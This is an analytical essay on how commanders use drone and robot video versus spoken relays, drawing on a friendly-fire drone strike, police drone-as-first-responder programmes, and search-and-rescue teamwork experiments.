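After he learned what had happened, he watched the recording and was stunned to see that the flashes pointed away from the road. He told investigators he was "completely confused" about how he could have seen the opposite while at the controls. He had the playback stopped and walked out.

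The direction of the shots mattered a great deal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an officer trusts Huff's report and puts the odds that the three men are insurgents at 20 to 1, and that Marines in that field would be ten times as likely as insurgents to fire west. If the officer sees the shots going west, the odds fall to 2 to 1. That leaves a one in three chance that the men are Marines, which is far too high to justify firing. But if the officer sees the shots going east because he or she expects insurgents, and insurgents would be ten times as likely as Marines to fire east, the odds rise to 200 to 1. The officer has then counted the same expectation twice, first as a reason to think the men are hostile and again in reading the flash as confirmation.

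The replay is imperfect evidence that the picture was clear enough to read. When the pilot watched it, he already knew that the men were Marines and which way they must have been firing, and this may have helped him see it. The analyst is a better witness because he saw the direction of fire live. His first guess that the men were friendly may have influenced him too, but he kept to his view of the direction after dropping that guess.

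Misreadings of this kind were a known danger. In *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, Greitzer and Andrews (2008) argued that troops needed training to counter false expectations under stress and fatigue, as well as training to recognise friend and foe. Their paper set out a research agenda but did not show that such training works.

Reading muzzle flashes correctly does not guarantee that friendly troops will be safe. *Friendly Fire Airstrike in the Vicinity of Arghandab, Afghanistan, 9 Jun 14*, an official report on a later strike by a crewed bomber, records that someone identified flashes at a position already reported as friendly and said they seemed to be "pointing out to the west", towards the suspected enemy. The bomber still struck friendly troops.

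### Extra viewers and the cost of delay

Before the strike, the 2nd Reconnaissance Battalion, which ran operations from Alcatraz, had changed its procedures to get missiles fired faster. One aim was to prevent "delay of missions by injection of comments" from analysts like the one in Indiana. The battalion wanted faster strikes because its Alpha company had been in gun battles almost daily, and Marines under attack were supposed to have air or artillery support within ten minutes. A senior US officer defended the quick decision at Sangin, saying that men on the ground needed help and the target might disappear. A commander in a hurry would also find the analyst's shifting messages unhelpful.

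Newman, by contrast, thought the analysts should have been more assertive and persisted until the crew accepted or rejected their assessment. The analysts replied that they had been trained not to intervene when US troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or signs of a possible war crime. Newman was therefore faulting them for following their training. He also overlooked how little the analyst in Indiana could do. The analyst had written down the crucial fact, but he could not speak to the pilot and did not know about the deadline.

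The coordinator said they "simply ran out of time", but eight minutes passed between the pilot's report of muzzle flashes and the authorisation, and saying "Analyst has them firing west, we disagree" takes about five seconds. Settling the question would have taken longer, because someone would have had to replay the video or ask Huff whether any of his men were firing west. A short delay would probably have been safe. Huff told investigators that the insurgents' fire had mostly died down and that he felt he had the situation under control. A sergeant in his platoon also thought the Predator had fired too soon for the Marines on the ground to assess the situation, and a senior Marine officer at the Pentagon called the decision "a rush to judgment".

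The battalion's argument is much stronger against giving every reviewer a veto than against letting reviewers report a disagreement. A veto can delay every strike while people far away decide, but a duty to report disagreement requires only one sentence and leaves the decision with the commander. Reports of every passing doubt could still become a nuisance, so the duty would probably have to be limited to facts that could change the decision, such as who is in the picture or which way they are shooting.

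Newman put much of the blame on Huff, who he said could have called off the strike at any time before firing. He recommended formal counselling for Huff and the two sergeants, but found nobody culpably negligent. Huff gave the wrong positions that started the sequence, but his power to stop the strike was of little use while he misunderstood where it would land. Newman also blamed "a lack of overall common situational awareness", which fits the evidence better than any one person's error.

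### Doubts that went unheard in later strikes

Later cases suggest that time helps only if someone uses it to check. According to the military file on the 2018 Somalia strike, published by The Intercept, the analysts on shift felt pressed to count the people in the vehicle quickly. A team that could review the recording afterwards found the woman and child. The inquiry ruled out poor video as a cause. It recommended telling each shift that accuracy matters more than speed, and the task force said that anyone in the operations centre could speak up at any point.

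The team in Qatar that controlled the 2021 Kabul strike had eight hours before the attack, far longer than the officers at Alcatraz, and still misread what it saw. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that supporting teams could send it further context only by secure chat, much the same limit the analyst at Sangin had faced ten years earlier. A careful review found signs of a child in footage from two minutes before the launch. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* cites press reports that CIA analysts elsewhere had indications that children were present. The Air Force's inspector general recommended adopting a procedure to counter confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence that fits existing beliefs, and sharing information better with the supporting teams.

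Another remedy is to train junior staff to object. *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (Maclean, 2017) describes a course in which new intelligence personnel in the Royal Australian Air Force practise high-stakes decisions in ungraded classroom scenarios. In the foreword, Squadron Leader Charles Vandepeer argues that the lowest-ranking person in a team may know the most about a particular situation and must feel able to say so. Such a course might have made the Indiana analyst more insistent. It would have helped more if the trainee in California had also taken it and learned to pass on a report he thought was wrong.

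Software can also keep a doubt from reaching commanders. On 28 February 2026, US missiles hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation blamed rushed planning, outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI tools. The case involved a stored target list rather than a supervisor watching a live feed, but here too an analyst had noticed something important. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that the analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, in a digital tool that was not linked to the database used to choose targets. Staff reviewed the building several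 more times without updating that database, and the remark never reached the commanders.

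## Police drones: describing the picture by radio or sending it to the command post

Police incident commanders often depend on a spoken description of drone video, as the ground commander in Uruzgan did. Sukh Bhela, a California police sergeant who has flown drones, run a drone team and commanded incidents, described the usual arrangement on the trade website Police1 in August 2026. In Bhela's example, officers have surrounded a barricaded suspect. Ninety seconds after launch, a drone is hovering over the backyard, and its camera shows the suspect, the fence line and a neighbour watering a lawn 30 feet away. The pilot is flying the drone by hand and is the only person who can see the video.

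The pilot describes the scene to the incident commander over a crowded radio channel. The commander relays a version of the description to the arrest team, and somebody then uses that version to brief arriving officers. Each retelling is a few seconds older and a little less accurate. If the second retelling leaves out a neighbour the pilot mentioned, an officer who arrives later could mistake the next person near the fence for the suspect.

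In 2024, NIST, the US standards institute, described much the same chain in older drone systems, where imagery had to go through the pilot or camera operator, and then perhaps the incident commander, before it reached anyone else in the field.

### A watcher beside the commander

Bhela recommends that officers agree on a communications plan before the drone takes off. Anyone whose decisions depend on the drone's video should be able to see it, including at least the command post and often the supervisor whose team will act on it. A tablet, a streaming link or a second phone placed where they can see it is enough.

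The commander is not supposed to watch the screen. One named person, whom Bhela calls the watcher, stands beside the commander and interprets the video. The watcher knows where the officers are, what the latest intelligence is and what the commander intends to do next, and the pilot usually knows none of this. When the pilot reports that the subject is moving west along the fence, the watcher can tell the commander that the subject is heading for a gap in the southern perimeter. The watcher says "no change" every few minutes and reports anything unusual at once. Bhela wants a single watcher because five people looking at one screen may each assume that someone else will speak up.

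The commander can also use the watcher to direct the drone. Officers assign the drone a task aloud, as they would any unit ("Drone has the back fence"), so the watcher knows why the camera is pointed there. If the picture stops matching the task, the watcher asks why and the pilot answers in a few words. The watcher then knows what the pilot intends, which a mirrored view doesn't show.

Every important observation should lead to a decision. If the drone finds an open gate, the commander should either send a unit to cover it within a minute or knowingly accept the risk. Bhela thinks a barricade needs the whole plan, while a routine area search might need only the relevant parts.

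When the command post has live video, the pilot no longer has to brief everyone on what events mean. The pilot still calls out what is happening, because the video arrives slightly late and the link can fail, leaving the pilot's voice as the only source. With a two-second delay, a man running at five metres a second would be ten metres beyond where the screen shows him.

### How far to trust the advice

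This is one practitioner's advice, and Bhela offers no measurements to support it. Police1 ran the article in a series sponsored by Flock, which sells police drone systems, although the plan does not require a department to buy anything. The reasoning is sound where the plan removes retellings, because the watcher tells the commander directly from three feet away instead of passing conclusions through several people on the radio.

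The watcher can introduce a different error. "He's heading for the gap" combines the man's direction with a guess about his intent, much as "flanking" did in Uruzgan. Bhela wants the commander to receive conclusions instead of video, but a commander who hears only the conclusion cannot tell how much of it the watcher saw. "He's walking west along the fence, and that leads to the gap" takes hardly any longer to say and leaves the commander free to doubt the guess.

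Another article on Police1 argues instead that a member of a tactical team should learn to fly, because a pilot without tactical experience may focus on the wrong details or overstep the role. A tactically trained pilot would probably misread fewer scenes, but would still not know what the commander had decided a minute earlier unless someone told them. A department could reasonably have both such a pilot and a watcher.

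In Miami Beach, a civilian employee flies the drone and analyses the scene, while a police officer handles the radio. The pilot is free of radio work but still has to interpret the scene while flying. CJTTEC's *Drone as First Responder*, a January 2026 brief from a US centre that tests police technology, describes this team and notes that little research exists on how best to staff such programmes.

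### Voice against video in a virtual ruin

An experiment at the University of Nottingham tested one of Bhela's claims, that a commander's team works better with video than with speech alone. Li, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Human Factors in Emergency Rescue*, divided 40 people into 20 pairs. One partner walked through a virtual collapsed building to find survivors, and the other acted as commander. The experiment used no drone or robot, so it involved no automation.

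Each pair did four runs. In two, the partners could only talk, and in the other two the commander also received a live view of the searcher's surroundings, which the researchers call real-time spatial video. The partners swapped roles so each commanded once with video and once without, and the order of the runs varied between pairs. The researchers tracked the searcher's position every second and gave participants the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire after each run. They excluded one pair as a statistical outlier, which left 76 observations from 19 pairs.

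| Measure | Result with video | Effect size (partial eta squared) |
|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | Lower | 0.99 |
| Completion time | Shorter | 0.66 |
| Walking distance | Shorter | 0.60 |

All three differences were statistically significant, with a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. Partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in scores associated with the change from voice to video, after excluding variation from other sources such as lasting differences between pairs.

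The figure therefore depends heavily on how consistent an improvement is, so a small but consistent improvement can score very high. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every pair's workload fell by exactly five points, from an average of 60 to 55. Partial eta squared would be 1, even though workload fell by only about 8%. Li and colleagues take their 0.99 to mean that video almost completely removed the stress of voice communication, but that doesn't follow from the number. They also write that commanders benefited most, yet the effect on workload was almost the same for commanders (0.90) as for searchers (0.91).

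The recorded conversations plausibly explain the time saved. With voice alone, commanders had to ask repeatedly what was around the searcher to work out where the searcher was. With video, they could compare the view with a map, and commanders and searchers talked less and took fewer wrong turns.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the participants had no rescue training, that the task tested only navigation, and that a virtual ruin lacks the exhaustion and fear of a real one. For police use, a more serious limit is that the commander guided one searcher and had no other duties, which made the job closer to the watcher's than to an incident commander's. The result supports sending the picture to someone who has time to look at it, but does not settle whether that person should be the commander. The researchers also did not measure situational awareness directly, for example with SAGAT.

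### Drones that launch from a roof

A growing number of US police departments keep drones on rooftops and send them to emergency calls, often ahead of any officer. Police call this "drone as first responder", or DFR. In a typical programme, staff at a command centre listen to incoming calls, choose the ones where a drone could help, launch one remotely and describe what they see to officers on the way. Chula Vista, California, started the first such programme in 2018. Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* reports that Cincinnati went from nine docked drones in July 2025 to 25 in March 2026, covering about 90% of the city. The city's police gave these figures at a session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio.

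These programmes often send the video further than Bhela's example does. MITRE (2023) quoted a description of an early system that streamed it to the phones of responding officers, supervisors and command staff. Fenley's *Calif. PD unveils new DFR unit* reports that officers in Fresno, California, can open the feed on a phone or car computer while the pilot describes the scene by radio. Fernández's *Called 911?* reported in November 2026 that New York's drones fly themselves to selected calls and stream to officers' phones.

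An officer driving to an emergency can hardly study video on a phone, and a short spoken report is sometimes enough. In Dallas, which began its drone programme in May 2026, a caller reported a man waving a gun in the street. The drone pilot told officers that the man had a mobile phone in his right hand and nothing in his left, so they turned off their sirens and approached more slowly. Police1's *Inside Dallas PD's Drone as First Responder program* quotes the sergeant in charge as saying that pilots "don't make decisions. They give information." Pilots can also send officers a link to the video.

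Officers can't use the radio to describe a scene when somebody else needs the channel. Police1's *How Dunwoody Police use drones to speed response and improve officer safety* describes a case in Dunwoody, Georgia, where officers at a hotel began struggling with a man and their supervisor ordered all non-emergency traffic off the air. A night-shift commander who had launched a drone saw on screen that the officers had the man in custody. He concluded that they needed no more units and that normal radio traffic could resume. Flock sponsored the article, but it describes a clear advantage of video, which let the commander check on the officers without asking them to speak.

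Remote flying weakens one of Bhela's reasons for relying on the pilot's voice. When the stream to the command post fails, a pilot near the scene may still have a picture or be able to look up, but a pilot in a distant crime centre is also watching a transmitted picture. Skydio's docked drones switch from a dedicated radio to the mobile network when they fly out of range, and Dallas police learned at a World Cup fan festival that they needed priority on that network. If the mobile network fails, the pilot and the commander may lose the picture at the same time, so the plan needs an officer on the ground who can take over describing the scene.

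### One pilot with several drones

In September 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, let Las Vegas police use one pilot for up to four Skydio drones. It gave permission to twelve more police and sheriff's departments in March 2026. Player and Stoltz, who work on regulation at Skydio, describe the system on the company's behalf in *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*. A single screen shows every drone on a map, with live video and controls for each one in the air. The software plans routes around buildings and handles low batteries and lost connections. The pilot can take manual control of any drone or, with one click, order all of them to pause, descend or return.

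Player and Stoltz say these features keep the pilot's workload manageable, but give no measurements of it. An FAA official was more cautious in March 2026, according to Zoldi's *FAA Sharpens Drone Rules for First Responders*. The agency was reviewing police requests case by case and typically limiting a pilot to about four drones. Applicants had to show that the extra aircraft would not raise the risk of a collision or an injury on the ground, and that communication and awareness would remain adequate as the pilot's workload rose.

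Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, expects the operator to become a "mission manager" who spends less time flying and more time interpreting video and talking to officers. Bry argues that one pilot per drone cannot work at scale, since a fleet of 168 would need "a gymnasium full of people". He has a commercial interest in this forecast because Skydio sells the alternative. Police1's *5 changes that will define the next generation of DFR* also reports Bry's more modest claim that the company's automatic tracking follows a chosen person or vehicle about as well as a novice or intermediate pilot would.

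Automation could well give a pilot flying one drone more time to talk, but when the pilot has four drones on separate calls, it may leave each commander with less of the pilot's attention. Suppose the pilot looks at each feed for 15 seconds in turn. Each scene then goes unwatched for 45 seconds, long enough for someone running at five metres a second to cover 225 metres. How well people divide their attention between several robots is a question for experiments on supervision, but these gaps already make a watcher at each command post more useful, because commanders can no longer rely on the pilot to notice everything first.

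The watcher also needs to know when the software has moved the camera. Skydio is training its tracking software to anticipate where a vehicle will go and to change the drone's height or position before a building blocks the view. A pilot can also make the whole fleet descend with one click because a helicopter is near one drone, and a commander at another incident across the city could then lose the view of a back fence without knowing why. The pilot would have to announce such changes to every command post, or the display would have to show them.

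### What the first trials measured

Scott Mourtgos, a criminologist and former police officer, ran what his university calls the first randomised trial of drones as first responders. The trial took place in Montgomery County, Maryland, between December 2025 and April 2026. Human pilots flew the drones and had to keep them in sight. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* gives results for 652 deployments. Drones arrived a median of 4.6 minutes after the call, compared with 12.3 minutes for patrols. When the department sent both, the drone arrived first nearly 74% of the time.

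In 19.5% of deployments, the pilot decided that no officer needed to go. Unlike the pilots the Dallas sergeant described, these pilots did more than pass on information. A wrong decision could go unnoticed because no officer would arrive to discover it. The published results cover speed and workload relief for patrols, but not how often the pilots were right or what supervisors understood from the video.

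San Francisco's planned 90-day study has a similar focus. *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026) lists its main outcomes as waiting time, response time and how each call ended. These are sensible measures for deciding whether to buy drones, but a test of Bhela's plan would have to compare command posts with and without a watcher, and ask each commander where people were and what those people were about to do.

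A shooting in San Francisco on 8 March 2025 shows what such a test could look for. Police had two drones over a backyard where a man was waving a gun. An officer on a neighbouring deck was asked whether he could see the man and answered, "Only his right hand." Nine seconds later there was a shot, and one second after that the officer fired four times, according to Mission Local (2025), which reported that it was unclear who fired first. Putman, in *Man brandishes gun at children, points it at San Francisco Police drone*, reports that the officer fired first. The man survived.

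An officer radioed that the man seemed to have shot himself in the arm, but when police presented the case about ten days later, investigators had found no shell casings from the man's gun. Anyone following by radio would have heard a guess made within moments of the gunfire. The drone footage showed the man moving along the fence, a much wider view than the officer on the deck described. It is unclear from either account whether anyone was relaying that view to the officer on the deck, so the case is not evidence that a better relay would have prevented the shooting.

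### When a commander watches too closely

Bhela once saw a commander stare at a drone feed for three minutes without dealing with a gap in the perimeter or answering a question about where to place units. The suspect did not move in that time. This kind of distraction is the best reason for keeping the commander away from the screen.

Some police trainers also worry that commanders watching video will be tempted to make decisions that belong to the officers at the scene. According to a notice on Police1, a training session will teach supervisors to use video "without overdirecting on-scene decisions". But documented cases of police commanders overdirecting officers this way are hard to find, and the clearest account of remote direction describes it as a success.

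In that case, officers in Kent, England, were trying to stop someone jumping. They later said they had lacked the confidence to follow the approach the negotiation coordinator wanted, and would have done almost anything the person demanded. The coordinator was watching live body-camera video and could direct the ground commander from elsewhere. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, credits the live stream with making that direction effective. The coordinator had expertise the officers lacked, which is a better reason to intervene than rank. Kent restricts the stream to people in the command chain who have the relevant skills and responsibilities.

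Austin, Texas, has a similar restriction for body cameras. Under rules the city issued in 2022, supervisors may open a live stream only if they have direct command of the incident. The camera alerts the officer wearing it with a light, sound or vibration when someone starts watching, and the system logs who watched and when. With the same kind of alert, a drone pilot could say less while the command post has the picture and go back to describing everything if the command post loses it.

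## Rescue teams searching rubble with and without the robot's view

The Nottingham experiment compared voice with video in a virtual ruin. Two decades earlier, the psychologist Jennifer Burke and the roboticist Robin Murphy had made a similar comparison with professional rescue workers, a real robot and real rubble.

In a 2004 study of a disaster drill in Miami, Burke, Murphy and colleagues found that robot operators spent significantly more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than steering it. The operators had trouble fitting the camera's picture into what they knew of the site, so they talked to teammates to compensate. But a teammate who can't see the picture has to rely on a description from an operator who doesn't fully understand it.

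### What the 25 teams did

For the doctoral dissertation *RSVP*, Burke (2006) studied 50 people during training exercises in California in 2004 and New Jersey in 2005. They came from urban search and rescue task forces, which look for people trapped in collapsed buildings. They worked in pairs, with one partner driving a robot through a confined space in the rubble while both looked for mannequins standing in for victims. Because a person drove the robot, neither partner had to guess what software had decided.

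In some searches, Burke gave the partner a mirrored view of the robot's camera, which Burke called "remote shared visual presence" (RSVP), while in others the partner depended on what the operator said. Burke also varied whether the two worked side by side or apart. Each pair searched more than once, which reduced the risk that a few unusually good teams would distort the comparison.

| Outcome | How Burke measured it | Sharing the robot's view | Separating the partners |
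|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | Number of mannequins found | Predicted the number found (coefficient −1.322, p = 0.05) | No significant difference |
| Shared mental model, the pair's common understanding of the search | Ratings of a map that each pair drew together | No significant effect | Richer maps from separated pairs (coefficient −0.425, p = 0.05) |
| Team process | On-site observers' ratings of communication, support, leadership and situational awareness | No significant effect | No significant difference |

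The negative coefficients could mean that sharing the view helped or hurt, depending on how Burke coded the conditions. If searches with the shared view were coded as 0 and searches without it as 1, −1.322 means that teams found fewer mannequins without the view, and the opposite coding would reverse that result. The study's abstracts don't state the coding, so the direction has to be inferred from Burke's interpretation that the shared view "may enhance" performance. On that interpretation, if the coefficient is in the same units as the outcome, as is usual in this type of analysis, teams found about 1.3 more mannequins per search with the shared view.

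A p-value of 0.05 is at the conventional limit for significance, and Burke made at least six comparisons, testing two possible causes against three outcomes. If neither cause had any effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one of the six would reach that level about 26% of the time, and two would do so about 3% of the time. Luck therefore probably doesn't explain the whole table, but either result could be a fluke.

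*RSVP* (2007), a conference paper, reports a slightly different coefficient for the shared view (−1.24, p below 0.05). It reanalyzes the same searches by the same 25 teams, so it adds little confirmation. The paper suggests a shared view may let separated teams perform as well as teams working side by side. The two kinds of team did not differ significantly, but a study of 25 teams could easily miss a moderate difference.

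Others have since described the evidence more confidently. The text of a US National Science Foundation grant that began in 2011, reproduced on the website Grantome, refers to unnamed recent work in which showing everyone a ground robot's view "significantly improved performance and situation awareness". If that work was Burke's study, the claim about awareness goes too far, because the observers rated awareness as part of team process, on which the shared view had no significant effect.

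### A second pair of eyes, or a better conversation?

Surprisingly, teams found more mannequins even though they did not work together noticeably better or understand the search better. One explanation is that the partner saw things the operator missed, which does not require deep shared understanding. An operator trying to get a robot over a slab may miss a hand at the edge of the picture, while a partner who is not steering may see it.

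The 2007 paper prefers another explanation, that the robot's view gave the partners common ground. This could be true even though the other two measures showed no difference, because both were crude. Observers had to judge awareness from what they could see and hear, and silence is hard to interpret. Each pair drew a single map, which could look complete even if one partner had supplied everything on it. The map therefore couldn't show whether each person knew what their own job required, which is Endsley's test of team awareness.

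An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting the partner see the video and mark possible victims, but not talk to the operator. If teams still found the extra victims, the gain would have come from having a second person watch the video. The distinction matters for a commander because a second viewer helps only while watching the screen. Common ground could still help after the commander has looked away, since the operator could refer to something they had both seen.

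Burke had not expected the separated pairs to draw the richer maps. Perhaps they had to say aloud where the robot was and what it had passed, while partners side by side could point or assume that the other had noticed. If so, a commander who moves into the operator's vehicle to be better informed might understand the site less fully than one who has the operator describe it. One borderline result is weak evidence for this, but it is a reason to keep the spoken report once the video works.

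### California and New Jersey

The results differed between the two exercises, and the 2007 paper suggests that the value of a shared view may depend on the users' field experience and how cohesive the team is. Both effects are plausible. An experienced searcher can recognise a survivable gap in a grey picture that means little to a novice, and a pair who have worked together for years may need the picture less because they understand each other's shorthand.

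Familiarity with robots may also have differed. New Jersey Task Force 1 adopted rescue robots early, after the World Trade Center attack. It was the only US urban search team known to own any, according to *NJ-TF1 and New Jersey UASI teams used robots at Hackensack collapse!* (2010), from the Center for Robot-Assisted Search and Rescue (CRASAR), a research group that takes robots to disasters. The task force also hosted a CRASAR event in the snow in 2005, but it is unclear whether this was the exercise Burke used.

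With only two sites, it's impossible to tell which of these factors mattered. The exercises took place in different years and states, and any difference between them could have changed the result. A rescue service couldn't tell from this study whether to give the second screen to its newest teams or its most experienced ones.

### Why seeing the same thing makes talking easier

In laboratory experiments reported in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks*, Gergle, Kraut and Fussell (2013) separated two benefits of a shared view that usually occur together. The view supports situational awareness by showing how far the work has progressed. For example, a surgical nurse who sees a nicked artery can prepare the sutures before the surgeon asks. It also supports conversation, because people who know they are looking at the same thing can say "the one on the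 left" and see at once whether the other person has understood.

Two people can be aware of the same situation without seeing identical pictures of it. Gergle and colleagues give the example of two fighter pilots converging on an aircraft, one by eye and the other by radar. The pilots get into trouble if only one of them can tell friend from enemy. Conversation requires more closely matched views, because words like "left" and "behind" mean the same thing to both people only if their views line up.

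In the experiments, which involved no robot or automation, pairs of students worked in separate rooms with a clear audio link. The helper could see a finished pattern of four blocks. The worker had eight blocks on a screen and had to choose the right four and arrange them. The helper resembles a supervisor who knows what should happen but has to get it done through someone else.

| Experiment | What the helper saw of the worker's blocks | Average time per puzzle |
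|---|---|---|
| Delay (12 pairs) | Live picture | 51 seconds |
| | Picture three seconds late | 69 seconds |
| | Nothing | 75 seconds |
| Rotation (32 pairs) | Picture the same way round as the worker's | 37 seconds |
| | Picture flipped and turned | 86 seconds |
| Field of view (24 pairs) | Whole work area | 55 seconds |
| | An area the size of four blocks | 59 seconds |
| | An area the size of one block | 68 seconds |
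| | Nothing | 92 seconds |

### A picture three seconds late

In the delay experiment, each pair solved 24 puzzles in about an hour. The live picture saved 23 seconds per puzzle compared with no picture. A three-second delay removed about three quarters of that saving, and the rest was not statistically significant. In earlier work, Gergle and colleagues had varied the delay between 0.06 and 3.3 seconds and found that communication broke down once it passed 0.95 seconds. A drone feed that reaches a command post two seconds late would be well past that limit. But the limit comes from a task in which one person directed every move the other made. An officer who is only following the general course of a search can probably tolerate a longer delay.

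The picture helped most when things were hard to name. Some pairs had blocks in plain colours, while others had tartan ones that needed descriptions such as two light blue stripes with a darker one between them. The tartan puzzles took much longer than the plain ones without a picture, but a live picture almost eliminated the difference. Few things in a rubble pile are as easy to name as a red block, so rescue teams may gain more from a shared view than people working with labelled equipment.

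The recordings show why the work took longer without a live picture. When the helper could see the worker move a block, the helper went straight on to the next instruction. Without the picture, the worker had to announce each step, and the announcements were unclear. In one exchange the worker said "I got it", which could mean that he had understood the description or picked up the block. The helper kept describing the block until the worker said it again. "I've got him" on a police or rescue radio could be ambiguous in the same way.

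### When left is no longer left

In the rotation experiment, Gergle and colleagues flipped the helper's picture horizontally or vertically and then turned it by 45, 90 or 135 degrees. They did the same to the target pattern, so the helper could still see whether the blocks were arranged correctly. But a block to the right of another on the worker's screen might appear above it on the helper's. Puzzles took 2.3 times as long as when the views matched.

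The researchers also compared a live picture with snapshots that the worker had to send by pressing a button. Overall, puzzles took 50 seconds with the live picture and 73 with snapshots. The live picture helped far more with turned views (an effect of 0.89 standard deviations) than with matching ones (0.25). Workers tried to compensate for turned views by sending more snapshots, about 12 on average compared with 5 for matching views.

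To see how the talk had changed, the researchers transcribed what participants said during the last puzzle in each block of trials. Two coders who did not know the study's purpose counted spatial phrases, such as "left of" and "at the top right", and remarks about progress, such as asking whether the partner was ready for the next piece.

When the helper and worker had matching views, the helper could tell the worker to put a yellow block "on the left side" and another on top of the black one, and the worker just did it. Spatial phrases became significantly less common when the views differed. One helper instead said "circle round back the other way" and then "keep going" seven times in a row while watching the block move. This worked because the picture was live. With snapshots, the helper would have had to wait for another image before correcting the worker.

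Remarks about progress did not become more common. Gergle and colleagues conclude that the helpers still knew how the task was going and had trouble only with wording their directions. This conclusion fits the design, since the helper's picture always matched the target. However, some of the extra time may have gone into silently translating the picture before speaking, not just into finding words.

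The slowdown would probably be smaller with a real robot, because a map or camera view doesn't normally mirror left and right as a flipped picture does. Rotation is common, though. If a robot drives south on a map with north at the top, its left is on the right-hand side of the map. A commander who looks at the map and says "go left" may send it the wrong way. Saying "go towards the street" avoids the problem if both people know where the street is.

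Alignment also matters with solid objects. In 2018, Feick, Mok and colleagues tested a device that turned a duplicate object in front of a distant partner to match how one person turned the original. People worked better when both saw the object from the same side rather than from opposite sides, and they preferred the same-side view.

### Losing track of the rest of the scene

The field-of-view experiment changed people's talk in the opposite way. Helpers who could see only an area the size of one block used spatial phrases about as often as those with a larger view, but the pairs made more remarks about progress, such as "ok, done". One helper asked the worker to "pan across" the whole puzzle before agreeing that it was right. Pairs worked at about the same speed overall whether the helper, the worker or the software moved the small window, though giving a second person control of a real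 camera raises other problems.

Even the smallest window cut the time by 27% compared with no picture. Widening it to four blocks saved a further 12.6%, and showing everything saved another 7.8%. A robot's narrow camera view can therefore be very useful for agreeing on what an object is but still leave the second person unsure about the rest of the scene. That person needs to hear less about the object and more about progress, such as which rooms the robot has already searched.

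The puzzles leave out the most important part of searching a collapsed building, which is finding victims when nobody knows where they are. The helper in the puzzles always had the right answer on screen, so the experiments show how a picture helps one person direct another, but they can't show how much it helps two people recognise something neither expected.

A rescue exercise from about the same time as Burke's comes closer to that problem. Riddle, Murphy and Burke's *Robot-assisted medical reachback* describes medical staff at a distance assessing a simulated victim through a robot and its operator. The medics used the picture they shared with the operator about half the time, and the researchers judged it critical for both to keep one. A medic judging someone's injuries clearly needs to see them, though frequent use of the shared picture doesn't prove that the medics would have done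 worse without it.

### When a larger group stops answering

Misunderstandings become harder to fix when the remote person has to deal with a group. Nashit, Fatema and colleagues (2026), in *I Had to Actively Inject Myself*, studied telepresence robots, which give a distant person a camera, a voice and a movable body in a room. A remote operator joined a treasure hunt in a mock gallery with one person on site in eight sessions and with three in another eight. Some tasks required the operator and the people on site to work together, while in other tasks each side could see different things.

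The researchers recorded each time the operator tried to contribute, whether anyone took it up, and what happened when someone misheard, couldn't see something or didn't know what a word referred to. Groups of both sizes tried to repair these misunderstandings in similar ways, but the larger groups finished the repair less often. Unrepaired mishearings and visibility problems soon led the group to ignore the operator's later remarks. When the people in the room could do a task without the operator, the operator became socially "optional", especially in a group of three.

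Sixteen sessions of a treasure hunt are weak evidence about emergencies, and the remote person was the operator, not a supervisor. Still, a commander following a search from a vehicle is in a similar position, because the people on site can often continue without an answer. Those people are probably less willing to ignore a commander than a fellow player. But a commander's rank doesn't help when they have misunderstood a message and neither side knows it, as happened with "Building 58" at Sangin.

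Having people repeat instructions back would catch many such errors. In a group, one named person should have this job, for the same reason that Bhela wants a single watcher at the command post.

### What mannequins leave out

The partner in Burke's study had to think about one robot and talk to one other person. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search* (2026) describes a much wider job for an incident commander, who has to piece together a profile of the missing person, coordinate several teams, revise plans quickly and keep everyone's awareness aligned. A robot's view that helps a partner find one more mannequin could take up time a commander needs to notice that two teams are searching the same floor. Burke's study tested pairs without a commander, so it couldn't detect this problem.

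Counting mannequins also leaves out what happens after a find. Murphy told Uncrewed Systems that it takes ten hours on average to free someone from the rubble. Engineers also need the robot's feeds to plan the extraction. If rescuers suddenly lift the weight off a trapped person without the right drugs ready, the person can die of shock and kidney failure. A team could score well by spotting a mannequin's arm without learning anything about the beam on top of it. In the mannequin searches, no one's safety depended on a partner ordering the robot to halt, which is the decision a supervisor most needs to get right.

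The robots have also changed since 2005. *Applying Ground Robot Fleets* treats fleets of autonomous ground robots as feasible, and suggests that language models could help people plan the robots' routes and combine their findings. When several robots search at once, there is no single view to share, so someone or something has to choose what the commander sees, which Burke's pairs never had to do.

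A newer experiment, University of Wisconsin–Madison's *How do robots impact search and rescue teamwork*, did include a commander. In it, 22 teams searched a virtual environment, each with a human mission commander, a safety officer and a navigator. The navigator was sometimes a human stand-in and sometimes a virtual robot, and performed equally well either way. The leaders' recorded brain activity still changed when they thought they were working with a robot, and the researchers believe the leaders were overcompensating. Brain activity can't show whether the commander knew where the navigator was or what it would do next, so the experimenters would have had to stop the search and ask the commander.

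## Maps against video: what each shows a supervisor

In Burke's study, the operator's partner either saw the robot's camera picture or didn't. Many commanders have a schematic instead, which shows where the robot is but not what it is facing. *LASSOing HRI* (2007), by Drury, Keyes and Yanco, compared two robot interfaces, one built around a map and the other around video. Eight people with search-and-rescue experience used both.

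Each expert drove a robot through a mock disaster site of about 2,000 square feet. They had 25 minutes to find victims, then five minutes for a surprise task, which was to return to a place they had already seen. The two robots had similar automation. In "safe" mode, for example, the operator steered but software stopped the robot before it hit anything. The experts had the full display in front of them as they drove, and nobody supervised them from elsewhere.

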